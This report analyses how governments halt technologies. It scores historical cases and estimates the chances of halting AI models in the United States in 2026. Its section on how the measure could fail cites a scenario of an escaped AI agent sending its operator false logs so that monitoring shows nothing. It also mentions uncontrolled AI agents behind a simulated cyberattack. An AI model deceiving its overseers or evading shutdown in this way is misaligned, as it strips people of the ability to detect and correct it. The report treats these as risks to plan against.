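Nobody appears to have published scores for these attempts, so the scores below are original to this report. One scorer assigned them knowing how every attempt had ended, which breaks two of the rules above. They illustrate the method but are too weak to support firm conclusions. A question mark means a reasonable scorer could easily have chosen the neighbouring score.

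| Attempt | Time allowed | Dependency | Expertise | Salience | Veto coalition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline: local bans and national suspension, 1924–26 | None | Low | High | High | High | Temporary |
| Leaded gasoline: first health limits, 1973–76 | Several years | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Partial |
| Leaded gasoline: near-removal, 1985 | Up to three years | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Partial, then lasting for road vehicles |
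| DDT: houseflies, gardens and many food crops, 1967–70 | Varied | Low | Low | High? | Low | Partial |
| DDT: remaining crop uses, 1972 | Six months | Low? | Low | High? | Medium | Lasting for nearly all crops |
| Concorde: cancellation, 1964 | None | Low | Medium? | High | High | Blocked |
| Concorde: limit of 16 aircraft, 1974 | Until the makers finished them | Low | Medium | Medium? | Medium | Partial |
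| Concorde: New York ban, 1976–77 | None | Low | Low | High | High? | Blocked |
| Concorde: grounding, 2000 | None | Low | Low | High | Low | Temporary, as intended |
| German nuclear power: first phase-out, 2000–02 | About 15 years | High | Low | Medium | Medium? | Partial, then largely reversed |
| German nuclear power: eight reactors, March 2011 | Days | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Lasting |
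| German nuclear power: law of 2011 | 11 years | High | Low | High | Low | Lasting |

Dependency on DDT in 1972 was low for the country but arguably medium for cotton growers, who used most of the DDT still being applied. Both salience scores for DDT are based on years of lawsuits and news coverage, because no good series of opinion polls exists. The 1974 salience score for Concorde is close to a guess.

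The expertise score for the 1964 attempt to cancel Concorde depends on whether it covers engineering or cost. The makers dominated the engineering advice, but the government wanted to cancel because of cost, and it had the Treasury's own economists to advise on that.

The New York ban gets a high score for its veto coalition because the federal government, which has power over aviation, had already approved the flights. A scorer who thought only a court could overturn the ban would have chosen medium. The German opposition of 2000 might also deserve a high score, because although it could not stop the first phase-out, it rejected the deal and could undo it by winning an election.

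### What each indicator predicts

Dependency depth does not predict whether a halt goes through. Both blocked attempts had low dependency, and all three attempts with high dependency ended in at least a partial halt. Dependency depth is better at predicting speed. Every attempt with high dependency allowed years, and the four that allowed no time had low dependency. Germany's shutdown of eight reactors within days comes closest to an exception, but the country had spare power stations that week.

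Eight of the twelve attempts score low on expertise concentration, so the indicator hardly varies. It fits the history of leaded gasoline well, because each attempt went further than the last as the number of independent scientists grew. It fits the New York case badly, because the Port Authority had its own experts and still lost, having never paid for the study it needed. Concentrated expertise may have its main effect earlier, by preventing anyone from making an attempt, which a table of attempts can't show. For about forty years after 1926, while Robert Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory dominated research on lead, no federal agency tried to remove lead from gasoline.

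Public salience was high in eight attempts, and those eight include all four kinds of outcome. Salience predicts when a government will act better than it predicts the outcome. The local bans on leaded gasoline, the grounding of Concorde and the German shutdown of March 2011 all followed a disaster within weeks. Salience is a poor guide to whether a decision will last. Most of the local bans lapsed once press coverage stopped, but Germany finished closing its reactors after public support for the closures had gone.

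None of the twelve attempts in the table has low salience, so they can't show what happens without public attention. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can, because hardly anyone outside the industry was paying attention when it began. A high salience score can also mislead, because public attention sometimes favors keeping a project going. In 1964, the British public cared about Concorde partly out of national pride.

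The veto coalition indicator matches the outcomes best. The three attempts with a high score all failed, and in the four with a low score, the authority achieved what it was trying to do at the time. The five attempts with a medium score had almost every outcome in between. The indicator also helps explain whether a decision lasts, since Germany's first phase-out left out the parties that later reversed it, while nearly every party voted for the second.

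There is good reason to distrust this result, because a coalition that won looks strong, which makes coalition strength the easiest of the four things to infer from the outcome. If New York's score were medium, the medium group would contain a blocked attempt, two lasting halts and several partial ones, so a medium score would not help predict the outcome.

### How easily luck could produce a match

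Suppose the indicators were worthless, and each case's score were a coin flip between high and low. Four cases have 2⁴ = 16 equally likely sets of scores. One set gives every success a high score and every failure a low one, and another does exactly the reverse. Either would look impressive, because an investigator can usually think of a reason for both directions. A worthless indicator therefore sorts four cases perfectly one time in eight. The chance that at least one of four such indicators does so is

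1 − (7/8)⁴ ≈ 0.41

A perfect match between four cases and one of the indicators would be weak evidence, because luck could produce it. With twelve independent cases, the chance of a perfect match by luck falls to 1 − (1 − 2/4096)⁴, or about 0.2%. But even a real indicator will be wrong in some cases, and luck becomes a much better explanation once the investigator accepts imperfect matches.

| Mistakes allowed in twelve attempts | Chance that at least one of four worthless indicators does this well |
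|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| One | 2.5% |
| Two | 15% |

The twelve attempts are not independent either. The same companies fought over lead in the 1970s and the 1980s, and German legislators wrote fixed closing dates into the 2011 law after seeing how the 2002 law had worked. Survey researchers adjust for such clustering by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With three attempts per case and a guessed correlation of 0.5, the twelve attempts count as only six independent ones. Four worthless indicators would then produce at least one perfect match about 12% of the time.

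The veto coalition indicator's good record rests on only seven attempts, because the other five were scored medium. If the seven attempts were independent and the scorer had not known the outcomes, at least one of four indicators would do this well by chance about 6% of the time. In fact, the attempts were not independent and the scorer knew the outcomes.

### Four more attempts

The choice of cases is another weakness. Leaded gasoline, DDT, Concorde and German nuclear power are all famous, and shutdown attempts that fail in committee rarely become famous. A better test would apply the indicators to cases that weren't used to develop them, such as the American supersonic airliner, Swedish nuclear power, asbestos, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer.

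The United States spent nearly $1 billion on a supersonic airliner between 1963 and 1971, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent*. President Kennedy had listed three grounds for stopping or redirecting the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and sonic booms that would disturb the public too much. By 1969 all three applied. When the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, more than 15,000 people filed complaints. President Nixon commissioned two expert reviews and both were unfavourable, but he continued the project, and his administration tried to keep the reports confidential.

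Opponents took the issue to the public. William Shurcliff, who worked at a physics laboratory in Massachusetts, helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time. Its membership grew to about 4,000, and by 1970 the aircraft was an election issue. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported that the House voted 215 to 204 against further funding in March 1971. The Senate did the same by 51 to 46, and Time's *How the SST Died* reported that 17 Republican senators had voted against their own president. Nixon's allies tried to revive the project in May and lost by 58 to 37. The Senate then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

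Britain had failed to cancel Concorde, a very similar aircraft, seven years earlier. Both projects had powerful makers and many jobs at stake. HistoryLink puts the layoffs from the American cancellation at 7,500. The projects differed in their defaults. Concorde would continue unless France agreed to stop, while the American project would stop unless both chambers of Congress kept voting to pay for it. Anyone scoring a veto coalition should therefore record what happens if the parties can't agree.

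Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options promised to end nuclear power eventually, but the two milder ones, which together won 58% of the vote, first let the country go from six working reactors to twelve. Parliament then chose 2010 as the end date. Reactors came to supply nearly half of Sweden's electricity, and only two of the twelve had closed by 2010, when parliament voted to allow replacements. Germany's 2011 law set a closing date for each reactor, whereas Sweden's policy set one distant date and let the country become more dependent on nuclear power in the meantime.

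The EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979. Its 1989 rule would have ended most uses in three stages, timed partly to when substitutes would be ready. The agency expected the rule to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, at a cost of $450–800 million. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, sent the rule back for lack of substantial evidence. He objected in part that the EPA revealed an important method for estimating exposure only after its hearings closed. A later ruling in the case, the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), kept the ban only for products nobody was making or importing when the EPA issued the rule.

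The ruling discouraged the agency for decades. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law behind the ban a dead letter. Congress rewrote it in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. In November 2026, the same appeals court dismissed every challenge to that ban because none of the challengers had shown a right to sue, so it never judged the ban itself (Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under this law to outlast an appeal. Industry can still win in that court, which had struck down the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride two months earlier (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

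CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed in 1987 to halve production. They later agreed to end almost all production by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. The halt has lasted, apart from some illegal production.

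These scores are also this reference's own:

| Attempt | Dependency | Expertise | Salience | Veto coalition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Lasting |
| Swedish nuclear power, 1980 | High | Low | High | Medium | Partial, then reversed |
| Asbestos, 1989 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Blocked for products still in use |
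| CFCs, 1987 | High | Low | High | Medium | Lasting |

All four cases have medium veto coalitions, yet two halts lasted, one came undone and a court blocked the other. The indicator that did best on the first twelve attempts can't distinguish the halts that lasted from those that didn't. Asbestos is the most awkward result, because a scorer in 1989 would have had little reason to rate the opposition as stronger than the one that lost over DDT in 1972. Makers of lead additives had also come within one vote of winning in court in 1976. A three-point scale misses a lot of the uncertainty when a halt must survive a court challenge.

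### Whether halts simply follow cheap substitutes

A simpler theory could replace all four indicators. It holds that governments stop a technology once something cheap can do the same job. Much of the evidence fits. Replacing lead added less than two cents to the cost of a gallon of gasoline, and the EPA let farmers and foresters use DDT again where it thought they had no alternative. Xie (2025) notes that many countries are moving toward ending coal-fired electricity, but that this progress does not extend to gas, which often replaces coal.

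Substitutes are not enough for an attempt to succeed, however. Nearly everyone had a substitute in the seven attempts with low dependency, yet all four kinds of outcome occurred. The two blocked attempts among them were both against Concorde.

Some governments also acted before a good substitute existed. *The incandescent light bulb phase-out*, a study of about 230 European Union and Dutch documents, reports that when the EU ban took effect, energy-saving lamps were slow to light up and contained mercury, and many halogen lamps were inefficient and due for a phase-out of their own. LED lamps became a practical choice only years later. In the case of CFCs, the prospect of a halt helped produce the substitute. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its research on replacements in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and expanded it again once a treaty looked probable. Factories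 began making the main replacement for refrigerators in quantity only around 1990.

A weaker form of the substitute theory still holds. None of the lasting halts left most users without a tolerable substitute by the final deadline. A government can sometimes order a halt before a substitute exists, if somebody can plausibly develop one in the time allowed. An investigator can check this by comparing the substitution time with the deadline, which is already part of measuring dependency. The original theory amounts to the claim that the other three indicators add nothing, and Concorde is the best evidence against that claim.

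### Larger studies

Research on coal power offers a much better sample. Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Prospects for powering past coal*, asked why some countries had joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out ordinary coal power. They compared the 69 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal, 14 of which were members. They tested 11 possible explanations using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no result.

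Membership depended mainly on two factors. Members relied less on coal for electricity, and they scored higher on an index of how well government functions, which covers transparency, corruption and undue influence on elected officials. Members were also richer. Exposure to air pollution did not make a country more likely to join, so Jewell and colleagues conclude that the cost of a phase-out and the capacity to bear it matter more than the benefits. A low cost was not enough, because a government under the coal industry's influence may subsidise a failing industry instead of closing it.

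Coal's share of electricity is a rough measure of dependency, and the government index partly measures how easily an industry can block a decision. The study therefore supports two of the four indicators, but it seems to contradict the finding that dependency doesn't predict whether a halt goes through. The likely explanation is that the twelve attempts include only governments that tried, and countries that depend heavily on a technology mostly don't. China, for example, got 69% of its electricity from coal and had made no promise to stop. Dependency may keep most governments from attempting a halt, but have less influence on whether the few attempts succeed.

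Fourteen members are very few for testing the coal study's 11 factors, so its simpler two-factor model is more believable. The study doesn't directly measure public salience or who employs the experts. It also explains only promises to close coal capacity early. Most of the countries that made them were giving up little, and the promises covered about 2% of the world's coal capacity.

The two main factors still held in *Phasing out coal for 2 °C target requires worldwide replication* (Vinichenko, Vetier and Jewell, 2023), which examined 72 national pledges that by then covered 17% of the world's coal capacity. It also gives evidence on whether pledges last. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, at least 11 European countries considered delaying or reversing their phase-outs. Germany and Poland, which have the largest coal fleets in Europe, then recommitted to their plans.

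Governments often pay to weaken the opposition, as Germany did with its nuclear utilities. Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, found that more than half of the countries that have pledged to phase out coal compensate those who lose from it, and that more ambitious pledges come with more compensation. It is unclear which causes which, but governments in a hurry would plausibly have to pay more to win consent.

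Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed about 160 candidate cases of people delaying, avoiding or abandoning technologies, and says that many need much more analysis. Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. States considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they forget technologies that nobody built.

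That is probably true of unbuilt technologies, but the bias may be the opposite for technologies in use, because a successful ban changes daily life and is more likely to be recorded in histories than a failed bill. Most of the examples in the essay also stopped before anyone relied on the technology, so they are closer to the American supersonic airliner than to leaded gasoline. It can also be hard to establish why they stopped. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw gasoline cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. The list would be most useful as a source of new tests. An investigator could pick out every case in which a public body tried to stop a technology already in use, draw thirty at random and give them to scorers who had never seen the indicators.

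The research group AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three investigated cases: nuclear power, cooling the planet artificially, and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. It also names CFCs among the plausible cases that the group has not investigated. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when the norms are backed by enforceable rules.

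Korzekwa also gives scientists a large role. Research on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth was almost taboo until Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. The number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. This supports the idea that experts have the most influence before anyone deploys a technology, and a table of halt attempts would miss that influence.

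Korzekwa's main doubt about the three cases is that nobody knows who would have received the gains. A vaccine that arrives a month early saves many lives but may earn its maker little extra. When gains are widely spread, few people have a strong reason to form a veto coalition. AI companies expect to keep a large share of what their models earn, so their resistance to a halt should be stronger than any resistance in the three cases.

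### Where AI differs from the earlier technologies

Earlier halts involved physical products, which are easier to control. Reactors are hard to hide, and Concorde could not fly without parts from Airbus, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them in hours. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules can prevent an invention much more easily than they can prevent the spread of something that already exists. This is discouraging, because a halt always concerns something that already exists. Good detection helped with CFCs. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was again making a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. No instrument can detect a forbidden model running on a private computer, and none of the sixteen attempts tests the indicators under such conditions.

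The supply of new frontier models is easier to control. AI Impacts points out that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and that training a leading model takes a lot of expensive, visible hardware.

AI also has far more uses than any of the earlier technologies. Lead had one main use in gasoline, and by 1972 most of the DDT still used in the United States went on a single crop, so the EPA could judge substitutes one use at a time and grant a handful of exceptions. An agency that tried this with a general-purpose model would face thousands of uses and as many requests for exemptions. General use may also create opponents of a shutdown in every industry, although their losses would vary so much that some might settle for small concessions.

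Long schedules, which helped governments stop the technologies people relied on most, are hard to apply to one AI model. Germany gave eleven years' notice before closing its last reactors, but a developer may replace a model within a year. A slow halt would have to cover a class of models, including some that don't exist when the order takes effect. Its drafters would need to define that class clearly enough for a court to apply the definition years later.

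AI may differ from past technologies most in the value of a partial halt. Removing 60% of the lead from gasoline spared many children, because the harm depended on the amount of lead. Korzekwa observes that most past technologies carried risks of this kind, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, removing nine out of ten copies would count as a partial halt by the definitions used here but still leave most of the danger. For harms that grow with use, such as fraud or bad medical advice, the same halt could still do a great deal of good.

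## Combining the indicators into a judgement about AI

An official deciding whether to attempt a halt wants one answer, but the four indicators may give conflicting readings. Combining them into one number requires deciding whether a good reading on one indicator can make up for a bad reading on another.

### An average, a weakest link or a profile

Suppose an investigator scores an AI system on four indicators, where a higher score means the system is easier to halt. It gets 0.9 on dependency depth, 0.6 on expertise concentration, 0.7 on public salience and 0.2 on the veto coalition. Few people depend on this system, but its defenders are well placed to block a shutdown.

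| Rule | Result | If salience rises by 0.2 | If the veto score rises by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean: add the scores and divide by four | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fourth root | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Weakest link: take the lowest score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

*Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023) explains that an ordinary mean lets a high score on one indicator compensate fully for a low score on another, while a geometric mean allows only partial compensation. With an ordinary mean, a campaign that raises public attention can therefore improve the overall score as much as one that wins over a hostile Senate. Under the weakest-link rule, which counts only the lowest score, the extra attention makes no difference until the Senate moves.

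Some researchers report more than one version of an index. V-Dem (2025), a project that measures democracy, calculates both additive and multiplicative versions of its electoral democracy index. The choice of rule matters a lot here because the results range from 0.2 to 0.60.

The alternative is a profile, which reports all four scores separately. In 2009, a commission on economic statistics led by Joseph Stiglitz argued for this approach by pointing out that a meter that added a car's speed to its remaining fuel would be useless to the driver, who needs to see both. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists* quotes this comparison but criticizes the commission's failure to link its measures as the weakest part of its report. That criticism applies here too, because an official can't tell from four separate scores whether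 the halt would work.

### Which rule fits the past cases

The historical scores fit the same scale if the score most favourable to a halt counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and the least favourable as 0. Both simple rules have problems even when applied to only five attempts.

| Attempt | Mean | Lowest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's ban on Concorde, 1976–77 | 0.75 | 0 | Blocked |
| Germany's nuclear law of 2011 | 0.75 | 0 | Lasting |
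| Asbestos, 1989 | 0.63 | 0.5 | Blocked for products still in use |
| CFCs, 1987 | 0.63 | 0 | Lasting |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 0.63 | 0 | Temporary |

The mean of the indicators does not distinguish New York's failure from Germany's success. The weakest-link rule, which scores each case by its lowest indicator, does worse because it rates asbestos above both cases in which a halt lasted.

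The weakest-link rule goes wrong for two reasons. Germany and the countries that gave up CFCs depended heavily on what they were stopping, but they allowed themselves years to replace it. And the June suspension gets a zero for public salience, although nobody needed the public's approval. The rule works better if the investigator compares the substitution time with the deadline, and counts salience only when voters or legislators have to agree. Germany, CFCs and the June suspension then pass and New York still fails, but the rule still gets asbestos wrong.

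A repair made after seeing the outcomes is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect this one to hold up, because public anger can't do the work of a system that dispatches ambulances and an expert report can't override a president who refuses to sign. It is therefore best to keep the profile but check first whether people could manage without the system at the deadline and whether anyone able to block the halt would do so. A bad answer to either question limits how favourable the judgement can be. Expertise and salience matter mostly by affecting who consents.

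### The three halts in the United States, December 2026

The ranges below are rough estimates of the chance that each halt would finish by its deadline and stay in force for its stated duration if the responsible authority made a serious attempt. They are based on judgement rather than a formula.

| Halt | Chance of success | Change that would move it most | Chance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
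| New-model halt, same day | 70–90% | Developers learn to separate American users from foreigners | 20–50% |
| Government halt, six months | 30–55% | A deadline of nine months | 60–80% |
| National halt, thirty days, only for models that companies run themselves | Under 5% | A president who wants it | 5–20% |

**The new-model halt** passes both checks. Almost nobody depends on a model in its first week, and only the president has to consent. The range stops at 90% because the only precedent involved a company that obeyed within hours, and another company might refuse or go to court. The power to order a halt comes from export law, so a developer that could identify its American customers could lawfully keep serving them. An act of Congress covering domestic users would remove that weakness.

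**The government halt** has missed its deadline once, when the Pentagon took about five weeks too long to remove Claude. The Pentagon would have met a nine-month deadline with more than seven weeks to spare. The next attempt should be faster because the Pentagon now buys from several companies. But this halt also covers civilian departments and the work contractors do for them, and nobody has published a list of every place where the model is in use. "Permanent" here means until the next president takes office, because a president can't bind a successor to an executive order.

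**The national halt** would have almost no chance if it included models that people have already downloaded, so the range covers only models that companies run for their customers. Even this narrower halt would need a new law, with the support of sixty senators and the consent of a president who has just asked the industry to police itself. The president's consent is the hardest to get, so a change in the president's position would raise the chance most. Even with that consent, the chance would stay low because the Senate could still block the law and nobody knows how a halt on thirty days' notice would affect the firms and hospitals that use AI. If the losses were severe, Congress might lift the halt within weeks.

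Someone else could choose figures twenty points higher or lower for the first two halts from the same readings, but a different order would be much harder to defend.

### Who should keep the measure up to date

The organisation that makes the judgement should have no power to order a halt and nothing to lose from one. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office is a reasonable candidate. It works for Congress and already audits departments. It would need to borrow people who can test AI models, and Congress would have to give it access to companies' records.

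The readings go out of date at different speeds. A sensible schedule would be:

- dependency depth: twice a year, and weekly for the first two months after a major release
- expertise concentration: once a year, and whenever an outside assessor gains or loses access
- public salience: monthly, using existing polls
- veto coalitions: after each election, major court ruling or new AI law

Each reading should carry an expiry date, after which nobody should quote it as current.

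### Shutdown exercises

Most dependency readings begin as somebody's guess about how the office would cope. An exercise replaces the guess with a recorded time.

Power companies have the most practice. On 13 and 14 May 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, simulated a blackout of its whole area. The drill had 255 participants on the first day and 244 on the second (Thomas, 2026, *2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary*). Staff had tested the phone numbers a day earlier. Some companies found small corrections to make to their plans, and a few had trouble with their simulators. In drills the previous autumn, companies reported every hour how much demand and generation they had restored, and some discovered that their plans needed more detail (PJM, 2026). An investigator needs hourly figures like these to fill in the restored shares in the dependency formula.

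Larger exercises test whether organisations can work together. GridEx, an exercise on attacks against the North American grid, is held every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to APPA, which represents publicly owned utilities. The organisers published their recommendations in March 2026.

Experience in banking suggests that an untested plan may not mean much, even when regulators find no fault with it. Large American banks must write "living wills" that explain how to wind them up if they fail. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that regulators had found no shortcomings in the latest plans from eight domestic and 56 foreign banks. But when three large banks failed in 2023, the government ran two of them as temporary "bridge banks", and depositors kept leaving while the banks lost value, according to *Resolution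 Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* by Travis Hill (2025), the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which handles failed banks. Hill thinks a sale over the first weekend is usually better. Even so, the FDIC required large banks to build their plans around a bridge bank until it waived the requirement in April 2025.

Hill wants regulators to test what banks can do instead of collecting documents. For example, a list of key employees filed last year is less useful than the ability to produce an accurate one when it is needed. The FDIC also found that its own staff often needed days to work out which bid for a failed bank would cost least, and a new computer model has cut that to hours. In June 2026 the agency proposed dropping more than half of what banks' resolution plans must contain, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of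 Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). The FDIC has been slow to test its own readiness. Its inspector general's page on *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* still lists regular exercises across its divisions among the recommendations it has not carried out.

Exercises on AI emergencies have so far been discussions. The first that the US government held with industry, in June 2024, lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts, according to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour games at the research organisation RAND. Players took the roles of the president's top security advisers during a huge cyberattack, and learned halfway through that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind it. They wanted a plan to find, track and shut down the compromised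 systems, but said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Any estimate of how fast a halt could begin should therefore include the time spent working out who or what is responsible.

A programme for AI could build up in four stages:

1. Officials choose the legal power, draft the order and telephone everyone who would have to carry it out. They record how long it takes to reach a person who can act.
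2. One office works without the model for a day and later for a week, recording how much of each job it completes.
3. Several departments that have named the same backup supplier switch to it in the same week.
4. A developer disables a model on request, and outside testers check that it has really stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues list this check among the questions officials must answer before issuing an order.

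The invented benefits office expected to restore half of its claims checking after a week without the model. If it tried this and restored only 35%, its overall loss would rise from 0.36 to about 0.41, and it would know that its other guesses need checking. Ambulance dispatchers and others who can't risk a failure could use simulators, as the grid operators do.

### How the measure could fail

An office that expects a drill can prepare for it, perhaps by picking a quiet week, bringing in its most experienced staff and putting off difficult cases. A similar problem had deadly results in Vietnam, where the American military judged progress by counting enemy dead. Scientific American's *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters* recounts that troops carried out operations with no purpose except to raise the count.

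Power grids show that a system can pass its routine tests and still fail in an emergency. Operators rely on "blackstart" units, power plants that can start without outside electricity, to restart the grid after a blackout. During a winter storm in December 2022, more than 150 of these units suffered outages, according to *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) from NERC, which oversees the grid's reliability. The grid survived, but recovery from a blackout that week might have been very slow. NERC also found that few of the units with a second fuel had been tested starting on it. A plant could pass its usual test on gas and then fail in a freeze, when gas runs short. The equivalent for AI would be testing a switch to another company's model when a halt might cover both models. Surprise drills at busy times would help, as would publishing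 the worst result beside the average.

Hidden dependencies are harder to deal with. A department may not know that its payroll supplier uses the model, or that staff open it on their own phones. NERC describes a similar problem in restarting the grid, where power plants need gas but some of the stations that pump the gas need electricity. Each company's plan can look sound until both systems go down. Working without the model for a week will reveal some of these links, but not the ones that matter only once a quarter. An AI system could also hide its own links. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the escaped agent sends its operator false logs, so the monitoring shows nothing wrong.

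Old readings are dangerous because they look like new ones. A reading of low dependency taken in a model's first week could be badly wrong three months later. Even recent readings can't rule out the sudden point of no return that Barnett fears.

Public attention can change faster than any schedule allows for. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing the political reaction to an AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down, but would have difficulty because the economy depends on building data centres and anyone can already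 download some models.

A shock would therefore change the salience reading overnight but leave the dependency reading unchanged or worse. According to Curi, most cybersecurity specialists think only defensive AI can counter the misuse of downloaded models. An attack could therefore make the public demand a shutdown just as hospitals and banks came to need AI more. An investigator should keep a second set of judgements for the week after a disaster. The chance of the national halt might rise from under 5% to between 10% and 40%. The range is wide mainly because nobody can say whom the public would blame.

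### When a society can stop things too easily

A government that can halt an AI system for good reasons can also halt one by mistake, to punish a company or to silence people who use it. The June suspension strengthens this objection. Small Wars Journal recounts Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government acted on disputed facts, with no independent technical standard, while openly hostile to Anthropic. Days before the suspension, Dario Amodei had argued that governments should have this power, but with protection against arbitrary use. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a federal judge found that blacklisting the company was unlawful retaliation.

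A hacker who seized a shutdown switch connected to hospitals and airports could also do serious harm, and this risk grows as society depends more on AI. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that requiring such a switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent, but that seems exaggerated.

One reply is to demand more evidence for longer halts. A law could set stages like these:

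| Length of halt | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to three days | Written reasons from a named official |
| Up to thirty days | A judge's provisional approval |
| Up to six months | An independent risk assessment |
| Longer | A vote of the legislature |

Suspending a new model for three days by mistake does little harm, so officials could act on weak evidence when speed mattered. The thirty days in the second stage would also give independent experts time to write the assessment needed for the third stage.

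Each stage expires unless somebody renews it, so an official can't keep a company closed by doing nothing. But a justified halt could lapse while the danger remained. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting a fixed date for the legislature to vote and letting the halt continue until it has voted.

Court review is a slower protection. By the time Anthropic won its main ruling against the blacklisting, the Pentagon had moved most of its work to other models. A company that wins in court after losing its customers also needs compensation, and the prospect of paying it might make officials more careful.

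Halt capacity doesn't measure whether a society makes good decisions about halts, so an investigator should score the quality of those decisions separately. Suppose a government considers 20 halts over ten years, of which four would be justified. It orders three of those four and eight of the other sixteen, so eight of its eleven halts, or 73%, are mistakes. Making halts easier to carry out would not improve that figure. To judge the quality of decisions, the investigator can check whether officials wrote down their evidence and the condition for ending the halt before they acted, whether independent experts agreed, and whether officials treated rival products with the same flaw the same way. The record should also include halts that officials rejected, because otherwise a government that missed every justified halt by never acting would appear to have made no mistakes.

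These protections depend on judges and auditors whom the government can't dismiss at will. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access for about five days during mass protests. By the definitions used here, it had a high capacity to halt. Where nobody can overrule the people giving the order, raising that capacity further could easily do more harm than good.
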